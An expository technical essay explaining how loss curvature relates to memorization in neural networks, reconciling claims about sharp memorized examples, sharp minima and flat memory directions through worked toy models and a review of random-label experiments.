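# Loss curvature of single examples and of whole datasets, and where neural networks keep memorized examples

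## Loss curvature, memorization and the apparent contradiction

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training examples. Loss curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes around a given point. The higher the curvature, the more a small move from that point raises the loss. Researchers have long used curvature to study why some networks do well on new examples and others do not. More recently, they have used it to look for memorization, the storage of particular training examples rather than patterns that many examples share.

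Memorized examples seem to sit at sharp points of the loss, and an older literature associates memorizing networks with sharp minima. But work since October 2025 has located memorized material in the flattest directions of a network's weights. These findings appear to conflict partly because papers use "curvature" for different quantities, so the definitions have to come first.

### Slope and bending with two weights

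Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and that near the end of training its loss, measured from its lowest point, is

L = 5w₁² + 8w₁w₂ + 5w₂².

The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, here (10w₁ + 8w₂, 8w₁ + 10w₂). Both slopes are zero at the minimum, where w₁ = w₂ = 0. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives. Each entry gives how fast the slope for one weight changes as that weight or another one changes. For this loss, its rows are (10, 8) and (8, 10).

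A direction u is a vector of weight changes with length 1. The curvature along u is uᵀHu, and a step of length t from the minimum in that direction raises the loss by ½t²uᵀHu. The curvature is 18 when both weights rise equally and 2 when one rises as much as the other falls. A step of length 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 0.09 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second.

These two directions are the Hessian's eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and 18 and 2 are their eigenvalues. The curvature in every other direction lies between these two values. Moving w₁ alone, for example, gives a curvature of 10. A sharp or flat direction is a combination of weights, so the claim that memory lies in flat directions does not identify a particular set of weights that stores it.

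Researchers often summarize the Hessian by its top eigenvalue or its trace. The top eigenvalue, here 18, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which always equals the sum of the eigenvalues (here 10 + 10 = 18 + 2 = 20). The full Hessian of a network with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries, too many to store, so they estimate one of these summaries or use an approximation such as K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones.

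Real Hessians also have negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downward. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026), a study of adapting the image-and-text model CLIP to new tasks from a few examples, found that the curvature can be negative even along the dominant eigenvector.

### The Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

Negative curvature is a nuisance for anyone who wants to rank directions by how much the network depends on them. The usual remedy is to keep only part of the Hessian. The loss on example i depends on the network's outputs, and the outputs depend on the weights, so the chain rule splits that example's Hessian in two:

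Hᵢ = JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ + Rᵢ.

Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and Cᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The remainder, Rᵢ, comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix is JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ, which omits Rᵢ. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, derive the same matrix by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current weights and taking the Hessian of the loss.

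Along a direction u, this matrix gives (Jᵢu)ᵀCᵢ(Jᵢu), where Jᵢu is the change in outputs per unit step along u. This value cannot be negative, because the usual losses are bowl-shaped as functions of the outputs. The standard loss for classifiers and language models is softmax cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. For this loss, the value is the variance of the output changes, with each possible answer weighted by its predicted probability. The variance shrinks as the model becomes confident. With two classes, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and 0.0099 when it gives one class a probability of 0.99. This shrinking, called saturation here, happens regardless of the other examples.

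For a dataset of N examples and a mean loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the mean of the per-example matrices:

G = (1/N)(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N).

The curvature of the whole dataset along u is thus an average of N nonnegative numbers. It can be close to zero only if nearly every example is insensitive to u, or if the few sensitive ones are outnumbered. With full Hessians, one example's curvature could cancel another's, but here averaging only divides each example's curvature by N.

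Dangel and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for softmax cross-entropy, because the matrix Cᵢ does not depend on the recorded label. To compute the Fisher matrix, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of every possible label for each input, forms a table of all pairwise products of each gradient's entries, and averages the tables using the model's predicted probabilities as weights. Averaging the results over inputs gives the Fisher matrix of the dataset. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the recorded labels instead, so the equality no longer holds. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, notes that the TrackStar method uses the empirical Fisher, while K-FAC uses the true one.

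### Three kinds of memorization

"Memorized" has at least three meanings in the experiments on curvature.

In image classification, memorization usually means that the network has fitted a wrong label. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. An Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, they got a network to fit 95.20% of the random labels without adjusting the training settings. Since random labels bear no relation to the pictures, the network can only have fitted them by storing individual pictures. Later experiments often corrupt just a tenth of the labels, so that one network contains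 both memorized and properly learned examples.

For language models, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines verbatim memorization as the exact reproduction of training data. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), uses a typical test. The model receives 64 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a training document and must produce exactly the next 48, always choosing the most likely token. A capable model can guess shorter continuations without having memorized them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using Wikipedia text from inside and outside that data. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced unseen text about 24% as often as text from its training set,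 so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was due to predictable text. The 48-token test of Merullo and colleagues leaves less room for such guesses than the eight-token test they use for famous quotations.

The remaining meaning comes from a score that Feldman proposed in 2019. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, state it as

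mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on example i, trained without i],

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If networks label an image correctly in 95% of runs that include it and 35% of runs that leave it out, its score is 0.60. An exact calculation would mean retraining for every example, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores from many networks trained on random subsets. About 32% of ImageNet examples came out at 0.3 or more.

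These meanings overlap but are not the same. An unusual photograph can have a high score even if its label is correct. A model may reproduce word for word a passage that occurs a hundred times in its training data, yet the passage's score may be near zero because deleting one copy leaves ninety-nine.

### Three claims that seem to clash

The claim that memorized examples are sharp is usually credited to Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*. They computed a curvature score around each training image and found that mislabeled and atypical images had the highest scores, which broadly agrees with Feldman and Zhang's estimates. Ravikumar and colleagues then proved that, under assumptions about the stability and accuracy of training, the memorization score has an upper bound that grows with this curvature. The relation is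 weaker in image generators. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that average curvature over the training images rose with the share of generated images that were copies. Once copying was heavy, though, the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it.

The claim about sharp minima is older and concerns whole networks. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalize better, and Keskar and colleagues connected sharp minima with worse test performance in 2017. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) briefly sketch this history in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. A network that has memorized random labels generalizes no better than chance, so by this reasoning it should end in a sharp minimum. Work on generalization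 alone does not establish that prediction.

The finding of Merullo and colleagues conflicts with both. They sorted the directions in a transformer's weight matrices by curvature, averaged over a large sample of data, and removed those with the lowest curvature. The edited models lost most of their memorized labels and recited text but kept much of their other ability. Bernstein and colleagues found a related separation in small image classifiers, though it depended on the layer. Merullo and colleagues attribute their result to averaging. Each memorized example has high curvature in its own direction, but averaging over many examples lowers the curvature in directions that few of them use. They write that these idiosyncratic directions "largely cancel in the average", but "shrink" would be accurate for the matrix they use, since its terms are never negative.

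The averaging explanation starts from the premise that a memorized example is sharp in weight space. Garg and colleagues' earlier work on single examples is not direct evidence for this, because it measured curvature with respect to the input pixels. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote but say it is unimportant for their point. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language summary from Goodfire, the company where they did the research, goes further and cites the earlier work to support a statement about changing the weights.

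### Four questions to ask of any curvature result

Loss curvature can be measured with respect to the weights or the inputs, and the two can differ greatly. For example, if a one-weight model predicts wx and has loss ½(wx − y)², the second derivative is x² with respect to the weight and w² with respect to the input. For x = 3 and w = ½, the weight curvature is 9 and the input curvature is ¼. In deep networks the two may well rise and fall together for many examples, but confirming this requires measurement.

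Curvature also depends on which examples are used to compute it. Researchers may use one example, a sample of clean data, or the entire training set with its corrupted labels, and the same direction can have high curvature on one set and low curvature on another. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, the dominant direction for the full dataset had low curvature on the test loss for Oxford-Pets, a set of pet photographs. Bernstein and colleagues separated memorized from general content more cleanly when they left the mislabeled images out of the Fisher matrix.

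The calculation can use the recorded labels, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix, or labels sampled from the model's predictions, which gives the true one. Again with two classes, if the model gives the recorded label probability p, the true Fisher matrix is proportional to p(1 − p) along any direction, and the empirical one to (1 − p)². For a wrong label that the network has not yet learned, with p = 0.01, the empirical value is 99 times the true one. Once the network has fitted the label and p has reached 0.99, the empirical value is 99 times smaller than the true one. Curvature measured with recorded labels could therefore fall steeply between two points in training at which curvature measured with sampled labels is the same.

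Finally, results differ in whether they give one number for the network or a value for each direction. The trace of a mean of matrices equals the mean of their traces, so averaging over examples does not lower the trace, even when it flattens every memory direction. Suppose a network has ten shared directions with a curvature of 20 each and a million memory directions with a curvature of 0.001 each. The memory directions are 20,000 times flatter than the shared ones, yet they contribute 1,000 to the trace and the shared directions only 200. This network would look sharp by its trace, even though its memories lie in its flattest directions. By contrast, the top eigenvalue of a mean of Gauss-Newton matrices can be far below that of any single example's matrix.

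Put to the work behind the three claims, the questions get these answers:

| Work | Weights or inputs | Examples | Labels | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Inputs | One at a time | Recorded | One number per example, averaged over training |
| Studies of sharp minima | Weights | Usually the training set | Recorded | Usually one number per network |
| Merullo and colleagues | Weights | A large sample of training data | Sampled from the model | One value per direction |
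| Bernstein and colleagues | Weights | Clean images only, or the training set | Weighted by the model's probabilities | One value per direction |

The claims about sharp examples, sharp minima and flat memory directions can therefore all be true at once, but this does not show that averaging causes the difference. One could test this by measuring weight curvature in a single network, using the same kind of labels throughout and changing only the set of examples. If averaging is the reason, a direction that is steep for one memorized example should flatten as examples that do not use it are added to the average.

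## Two small models of how averaging flattens memory directions

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how averaging can flatten memory directions. Suppose a network has memorized 100 of the 1,000 examples in a dataset. Every example has a Gauss-Newton curvature of 1 along one shared direction. Each memorized example also has a curvature of 25 along its own private direction, to which no other example is sensitive. All the directions are orthogonal.

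For a memorized example taken alone, the private direction has 25 times the curvature of the shared one. In the average over the dataset, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, because its curvature is 1 for every example. The private direction has a curvature of 25 for one example and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 25/1,000 = 0.025, which is 1/40 of the shared direction's curvature.

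With N examples, the private direction has an average curvature of 25/N, which falls below the shared direction's once N exceeds 25, the ratio of the two curvatures on a single example. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a private direction's curvature on its own example would have to be more than 50,000 times the shared direction's for its average to stay higher.

The model also helps explain why deleting flat directions could remove memories with little effect on other examples. If the loss stays quadratic over the distance, moving one unit along a private direction raises the loss of its memorized example by 12.5 and the mean loss by 0.0125. The same movement along the shared direction raises every example's loss by 0.5. Moving one unit along all 100 private directions at once raises the mean loss by 1.25, which is more than the shared direction does, but only the 100 memorized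 examples are affected. An edit that deletes the flattest directions first would therefore delete all the private directions before the one that the other 900 examples use.

### Memorization still raises total curvature

Before the network memorizes anything, the trace of the averaged matrix is 1. After it memorizes 100 examples, the trace is 1 + 100 × 0.025 = 3.5. If it memorized all 1,000, the trace would be 26. The top eigenvalue is 1 in all three cases. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether memorization made the network sharper if one measured the trace and the other the top eigenvalue.

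In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) prove a general version of this split. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights move slightly. It can use the small move that most raises the loss on the whole dataset, or find such a move for each example separately and average the increases. For very small moves, the increase for the whole dataset is proportional to the top eigenvalue of the averaged Hessian, and the average of the per-example increases is proportional to its trace. The proof assumes one output per example and a perfect fit, so each example's Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue.

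The hundred-memory model fits that setting if each example has one output. An ordinary example then has an eigenvalue of 1 and a memorized one has 26, so the mean over 900 ordinary and 100 memorized examples is again 3.5. (Each memorized example's matrix also has cross terms between its two directions, but they raise the top eigenvalue of the average by less than 0.3%.) Sharpness-aware training on the full dataset would therefore not penalize curvature along the private directions, but applying it to one example at a time would. The theorem covers losses that reach a minimum at the recorded label, such as squared error, but not cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the outputs grow.

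The trace also matters for editing, because Merullo and colleagues use it to decide how many directions to keep. In OLMo-2, they kept the steepest directions that together made up 60% of the trace. In this toy model, the shared direction and 44 of the private ones make up 60% of the trace (2.1 of 3.5). The edit would erase 56 memories and keep 44, although all 100 private directions are equally flat.

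### Dilution and cancellation

Merullo and colleagues use the word "cancel" for what happens to private directions, but the word fits opposing gradients rather than curvatures. For instance, two examples could have losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², where w is a single weight. At w = 0, the slopes are −1 and +1, so their mean is zero. The curvatures are both 1, so the mean loss has a minimum there with curvature 1.

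*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the general reason: Gauss-Newton terms are never negative, so "there can be no cancellation" between examples. Cancellation is possible in the full Hessian because it adds a remainder term, which multiplies the slope of the loss by the curvature of the network's outputs, and either can be positive or negative. But that slope goes to zero as the network fits an example, so the remainder is smallest for the examples the network has memorized well.

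Private directions are different but not opposite. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) works out how this affects the sum of m gradients of equal size. If the gradients are at right angles, the squared length of their sum is about m times that of one gradient. If they all pointed the same way, it would be m² times as large, and it could be zero only if they opposed each other.

The difference between dilution and cancellation is measurable. Dilution divides a private curvature by exactly N, and the 100 memories still contribute 2.5 to the trace. Cancellation has no fixed rate and would also remove the curvature from the trace. Goodfire's plain-language account describes the mechanism correctly: a direction is flat when moving along it changes the loss on very few examples.

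### What happens when private directions overlap

The private directions in the model are at right angles to each other. Bernstein and colleagues expect directions that encode particular samples to be "largely orthogonal", and the argument depends on this.

Chance overlaps between private directions raise the curvature only slightly. A hundred random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions are not quite at right angles, and their steepest combination has an average curvature of about 0.030, compared with 0.025 if they were exactly at right angles. The increase is much larger if all the memorized examples rely partly on the same weights, perhaps to suppress the answer the network would otherwise give. Suppose this gives every pair of private directions a cosine of 0.1. The steepest combination then has a curvature of 0.025 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 0.27, about eleven times the value without overlap.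 At a cosine of 0.4, it reaches 1.015, which is higher than the curvature of the shared direction. An edit that removes only flat directions would leave this common part of the memories in place.

The other examples can also be slightly sensitive to a private direction. If each of the other 999 has a curvature of 0.1 along it, the average is (25 + 99.9)/1,000, or about 0.125, and four-fifths of that comes from those 999 examples. As the dataset grows, the average falls toward 0.1 instead of zero. In a real network, then, the flatness of a memory direction may depend mainly on how sensitive the other examples are to it.

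### Saturation

The loss on a single memorized example may also be flat, even before averaging. For two classes, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) writes the loss as −log p, where p is the probability of the recorded label and depends on a single output z. The first derivative of the loss with respect to z has size 1 − p, and the second derivative is p(1 − p). The example's Gauss-Newton curvature along a direction is therefore p(1 − p) times the square of the rate at which z changes in that direction.

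Suppose a unit step along a private direction changes z by 10. The curvature is then 0.25 × 100 = 25 at p = 0.5, as in the model, and 0.0099 × 100 = 0.99 at p = 0.99. Saturation reduces the curvature by a factor of about 25, as much as averaging over 25 examples would.

Training can greatly reduce this curvature, because a network can raise its confidence just by scaling up its last layer. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles z, which takes p from 0.99 to about 0.9999 and makes p(1 − p) about 97 times smaller. The output also becomes twice as sensitive to the weights of earlier layers, which multiplies the squared sensitivity by 4, so the curvature along those weights falls by a factor of about 24.

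With more than two classes, p(1 − p) becomes the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is now the vector of predicted probabilities. All entries of this matrix go to zero as one probability approaches 1.

Saturation lowers the curvature of memory directions below that of shared ones only if the memorized examples are more saturated than the rest. If the ordinary examples also reach p = 0.99, the shared curvature shrinks by the same factor and the order does not change. A difference in saturation is plausible for recited text, where the model is nearly certain of each next token, while in ordinary text many tokens are hard to predict. It is less plausible for a classifier that has fitted its correct and incorrect labels equally well.

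To separate the two explanations, one can measure the curvature of the memorized example alone, along its private direction, in the trained network. Under dilution this curvature is still 25, and only averaging with other examples lowers it. Under saturation it has already fallen to 0.99. One can then repeat the measurement without the factor p(1 − p), using only the squared change in the output. A value of 100 would confirm that the example still depends on the direction and that its curvature is low because the network is confident. *Edge of Stability* makes this comparison for whole datasets, and late in training the top eigenvalue without the factor kept rising while the ordinary one fell. Both effects can occur in one network, where saturation would reduce the curvature from 25 to 0.99 and averaging over 1,000 examples would reduce it further to 0.00099.

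Saturated memories are also more fragile than their curvature suggests. At p = 0.99, z is about 4.6. A full unit step against the memory takes z to −5.4 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 5.4, whereas an estimate from the slope and curvature at the starting point gives about 0.6. Deleting a weight component is a similarly large step, so it can destroy a memory even where the loss looked almost flat.

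### Frequency and confidence in one formula

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) derives a case where both factors appear together. It concerns a linear classifier with many classes, which for a language model are the possible next tokens. Let πₖ be the fraction of examples in class k, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class on those examples. The curvature with respect to the weights for class k is then approximately

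πₖ × p(1 − p) × (the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x in class k).

The first factor is dilution and the second is saturation. If one class makes up 10% of the data and another 0.1%, the rare one is 100 times flatter at equal confidence. It is about 2,500 times flatter if the model also has p = 0.99 on the rare class and 0.5 on the common one. At the start of training, when all weights are zero, the model gives every class the same probability on every example, and all classes have the same curvature. The flat directions appear only as the model learns which class each example belongs to.

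The formula holds only when πₖ is well above one over the number of classes. Below that, the small probabilities that the classifier assigns to class k on other classes' examples add up to as much curvature as the class's own examples contribute. This is the same incidental sensitivity as in the previous model, and it matters for memorization because we would expect it for a class with a single example.

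The same paper proves a result about training speed for a simplified problem in which all the examples of a class are identical and different classes use different inputs. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where t is training time. Once this loss is small it nearly equals 1 − p, so the class's curvature is about πₖ × 1/(πₖt) = 1/t, which doesn't depend on the class's frequency. A class with a hundredth of the examples has a hundredth of the weight in the average, but its 1 − p is a hundred times larger, so the two effects cancel.

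The outcome is different under sign descent, which the paper uses as a simple stand-in for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Sign descent fits all the classes at the same rate, so p is the same for each class and curvature stays proportional to frequency. So averaging alone does not guarantee that rare content ends up flatter. In this problem, at least, it depends on how fast the optimizer fits rare examples relative to common ones.

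### Memorized examples that the sample leaves out

Third, a memory direction can appear flat because researchers estimate curvature from a sample of the training data, and the sample may not contain the memorized example. This can happen regardless of the example's properties.

Suppose someone estimates the curvature in the first model from 100 of the 1,000 examples, picked at random. The estimate for the shared direction is always 1. The sample will include about ten of the memorized examples, and their private directions will each have a measured curvature of 25/100 = 0.25. The other ninety or so private directions will have a measured curvature of zero. These estimates are right on average, since a tenth of 0.25 is 0.025, but wrong for each memorized example. *New insights and perspectives* argues that the Gauss-Newton matrix is easier to estimate from a subset than the Hessian, because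 its terms cannot cancel. That is a good argument for directions that many examples share, but it helps little with a direction that only one example uses.

In practice the samples are small compared with the training sets. Merullo and colleagues used 10,000 of more than a million images for their ImageNet models. If they picked the images at random, about 1,000 had wrong labels, so memorized images as a group were well represented, but any particular one had less than a 1% chance of being included. For their language models they used about 20 million tokens from a training corpus of trillions. Bernstein and colleagues deliberately excluded the memorized images from their clean-data measurements.

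One can test for this route by adding the missing example to the sample and measuring the curvature again. If absence was the cause, the curvature along the example's direction should rise from zero to 25/n for a sample of n examples. Under dilution or saturation, the example was already in the average. A successful edit cannot show which route was responsible, because all three put the memory at the bottom of the ranking, where the edit removes it.

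### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues analyse a different small model, in which a linear regression memorizes wrong labels. Each example has r useful features and d "barcode" features. Useful feature j is a random sign, +1 or −1, times a fixed strength μⱼ. The barcode features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They are unrelated to the correct label, but they differ between examples, so the regression can use them to tell examples apart.

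The correct label has r components, one for each useful feature, and component j is the feature's sign times a fixed size aⱼ. Before training, each component flips sign with probability ρⱼ. If aⱼ = 1 and ρⱼ = 0.1, the component's average training value is 0.8 times its correct value, and the rest is noise with mean zero and variance 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The matrix Σ has these noise variances on its diagonal, so its trace Tr(Σ) is the total noise variance over the r components.

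Least squares then fits all the features to n noisy labels. The effect of the barcodes follows in a few steps:

1. Remove from the labels and the barcodes everything that the useful features can account for. This uses up r of the n degrees of freedom. The correct part of the labels disappears entirely, and only noise remains.
2. Fit the remaining noise with the d barcode features. The two are independent, so the ideal coefficients are zero and any others come from chance correlations in the training set. For noise of variance σ², each coefficient has an average variance of σ²/(n − r − d − 1).
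3. Apply the coefficients to a new example. Its barcode features have variance 1 and no connection to the old ones, so each coefficient adds its own variance to the expected squared error.

Adding up the d coefficients for all r components gives the error that the barcodes cause, which is also the amount that deleting them after training would save:

ΔR = Tr(Σ) × d/(n − r − d − 1).

The table gives three cases, each with 1,000 examples and nine useful features. In all three, a = 1 and ρ = 0.1, so Tr(Σ) = 9 × 0.36 = 3.24. For comparison, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 9.

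| Barcode features, d | Share of label noise fitted in training | Error saved by deleting the barcodes | Feature variance needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9% | 0.324 | 1.30 |
| 495 | 50% | 3.24 | 1.71 |
| 900 | 91% | 32.4 | 1.95 |

The saving grows steeply as the regression comes close to fitting all the noise. The formula requires n − r > d + 1, however, which leaves too few barcode features to fit every label exactly, whereas the image classifiers that the model is meant to illustrate did reach 100% training accuracy.

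The last column concerns useful features that are weak. For half the squared error, the curvature along a feature is the average of its square, which is μⱼ² for a useful feature and 1 for a barcode feature. With unlimited data, any useful feature with μⱼ² above 1 would be steeper than all the barcodes. In a finite sample, chance makes some combinations of barcode features steeper than 1 and others flatter. With d = 900 their curvatures range from about 0.002 to 3.8. A useful feature separates from this spread only if

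μⱼ² > 1 + √(d/(n − r)).

Suppose a feature has a variance of 1.5. With 90 barcode features, the threshold is 1.30, and one of the steepest directions in the sample largely lines up with the feature. With 495 barcode features, the threshold is 1.71, and the feature mixes with the barcodes, so no cut-off keeps the feature and discards the noise. Raising the number of examples to 2,500 would lower the threshold to 1.45 and make the feature detectable again.

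Mixing adds substantial error when an edit keeps only some of the directions. Bernstein and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the error of such an edit. For this feature, keeping every direction gives an error of 0.04 in the feature's own component of the label, because the regression learned labels that were 0.8 times their proper size. If the edit keeps directions that capture only half of the feature, the error rises to about 0.47. But the edit also removes noise, which lowers the error. When few labels are wrong, there is little noise to remove and keeping every direction is best. With more wrong labels, the best edit discards some of the flattest directions, but not so many that it loses too much of the weak features.

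Even among the barcodes, it makes sense to start with the flattest directions, because the noise in a fitted coefficient is proportional to one over the curvature in its direction. In directions where the training barcodes hardly vary, least squares can fit anything only with large coefficients, which cause large errors on new examples, whose barcodes vary normally. With d = 900, the coefficient noise is about 1,700 times as large in the flattest barcode directions as in the steepest.

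The barcode model works differently from private directions because every example uses every barcode direction. Bernstein and colleagues nevertheless present it as a simplified version of the same mechanism. They measure how widely examples use a direction with a participation ratio, which is 1 if all n examples contribute equally to its curvature and 1/n if only one does. For a private direction among 1,000 examples, the ratio is 0.001. For a single barcode feature, it is about one third, the value for squares of normally distributed numbers. The barcode model also doesn't involve saturation, since the second derivative of the squared error is constant.

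More data also has different effects in the two models. In the barcode model, it shrinks the coefficients that hold the memorized noise, while the curvature along each barcode feature stays near 1. Along the direction given by one example's 900 barcode values, that example alone has a curvature of about 900, whether its label is right or wrong. Averaging over 1,000 examples lowers this to 1.9, and averaging over 100,000 lowers it to 1.01, close to the floor of 1. Along a private direction, a curvature that starts at 25 drops to 0.025 with 1,000 examples and 0.00025 with 100,000, and it keeps falling as more are added.

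## Networks trained on random labels

The expectation that memorization makes a network sharp comes from an argument about how precisely its weights must be set. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) designed a training algorithm that looks for flat minima, large connected regions of weight space where the error stays about the same. The algorithm did better than ordinary backpropagation on a stock-market prediction task. They justified it by minimum description length, the principle that a model describable in fewer bits should overfit less, and developed the idea further in 1997.

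The curvature of the loss determines how precisely the weights must be set. If the loss may rise by at most δ, a combination of weights with curvature h can be off by up to √(2δ/h). If the curvature is 100 times higher, the combination must be set ten times more precisely, which takes about 3.3 more bits.

A network that fits random labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 has to store about 166,000 bits, because no pattern in the images can shorten the labels. By this reasoning, it should end in a sharper minimum than a network that learned the real labels, but the argument does not determine which directions get the extra precision. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels has about 1.65 million weights, so a tenth of a bit per direction would be enough if spread evenly. On this rough count, the curvature in each direction would be only 15% higher.

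### Large batches

Modern interest in sharp minima dates from work on batch size, the number of examples in each training step. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w move by up to ε(|w| + 1) and searched for the highest loss in that range. The score is the rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100.

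For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.001, the score was 8.68 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. Since the original loss was near zero, the loss could rise by about 0.09 after small-batch training and about 9 after large-batch training. Test accuracy was 89.24% and 87.26%, respectively. In all six networks, the large-batch solution was sharper, by factors between about 9 and 220, and did worse on the test set. But the factor was a poor predictor of the drop in test accuracy. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the large-batch solution was 167 times sharper and 0.2 percentage points less accurate, while for one trained on CIFAR-100 it was 9 times sharper and 3.1 points less accurate.

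These results are weak evidence about memorization, because both kinds of training used the same correct labels and fitted nearly all of them. Keskar and colleagues deny that overfitting explains the gap. The two kinds of training differed in the path they took. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, traced the effect to the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Higher ratios led to wider minima and better generalization, and multiplying both by the same factor barely changed the outcome, up to a limit.

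### True labels against random labels

Random labels make a better test of memorization. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) trained VGG networks (a standard convolutional design) on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Using the sharpness score of Keskar and colleagues, with ε = 0.0005, they found that larger networks were sharper when trained on random labels than on true ones, as expected, but smaller networks were less sharp.

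They concluded that sharpness has to be read together with the size of the weights. Their reason is a bound on the test loss of a network whose weights receive random noise of standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is at most

training loss + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ))/m],

where m is the number of training examples and expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes. Less noise lowers the expected sharpness but raises the last term, so neither is informative without the other. When they plotted the two against each other, the networks separated properly. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, those with random labels needed larger weights.

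In another experiment in the same paper, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 correctly labeled images plus a varying number of randomly labeled ones. This setup is closer to the networks in later sections, which learn some examples and memorize others. Every network fitted the 10,000 correctly labeled images perfectly, and test error rose with the number of random labels. The norm of the weights rose with test error, but sharpness did not predict test error well.

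Other comparisons support the older view more clearly. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) found that the flat region around minima on CIFAR-10 was larger for natural labels than for random ones. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) varied the share of random labels from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its sharpness measure, which does not depend on the scale of the weights, tended to rise with that share.

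A network's sharpness doesn't measure how many examples it has memorized, because networks that have memorized the same labels can differ in sharpness. Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced 25% or 50% of MNIST's labels with random ones and kept the networks that had fitted at least 99.9% of them. Those trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size did better on clean validation images and tended to have Hessians with smaller norms (the correlation with the ratio was −0.58).

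Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, also compared real with random data, but they measured sensitivity to the inputs. They counted the images that have a differently classified point within a small distance, and found many more such images for networks trained on noise. This count reflects how close the decision boundaries lie to the images, which does not determine how the loss curves as the weights change.

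In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify the training images correctly and to misclassify a second set from the same source, rather than using random labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ordinary training gave 97.1% test accuracy and this "poisoned" training gave 28.2%, with 100% training accuracy in both cases. The poisoned training also reached a much sharper minimum. In a two-dimensional example, the poisoned network's training points sat on small islands surrounded by the other class, where a slight shift of the boundary would misclassify them. The poisoned network has learned a wrong rule, and every correctly labeled training image is an exception to it. That may be why its sharpness shows up so strongly in an average over the training set.

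Huang and colleagues also estimated the volume of the region around each minimum in which the loss stays below 0.1. For SVHN, the regions around good minima were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. Such a large ratio can come from a small difference in width, because volume multiplies widths over every dimension. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of a ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10, a region 9% wider in each direction has a volume about 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

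### Making classes closer without memorization

If narrow margins make a minimum sharp, a network should reach a sharper minimum when its classes lie closer together, even if it memorizes nothing. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested this in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* with 100 points on two concentric circles, one for each class.

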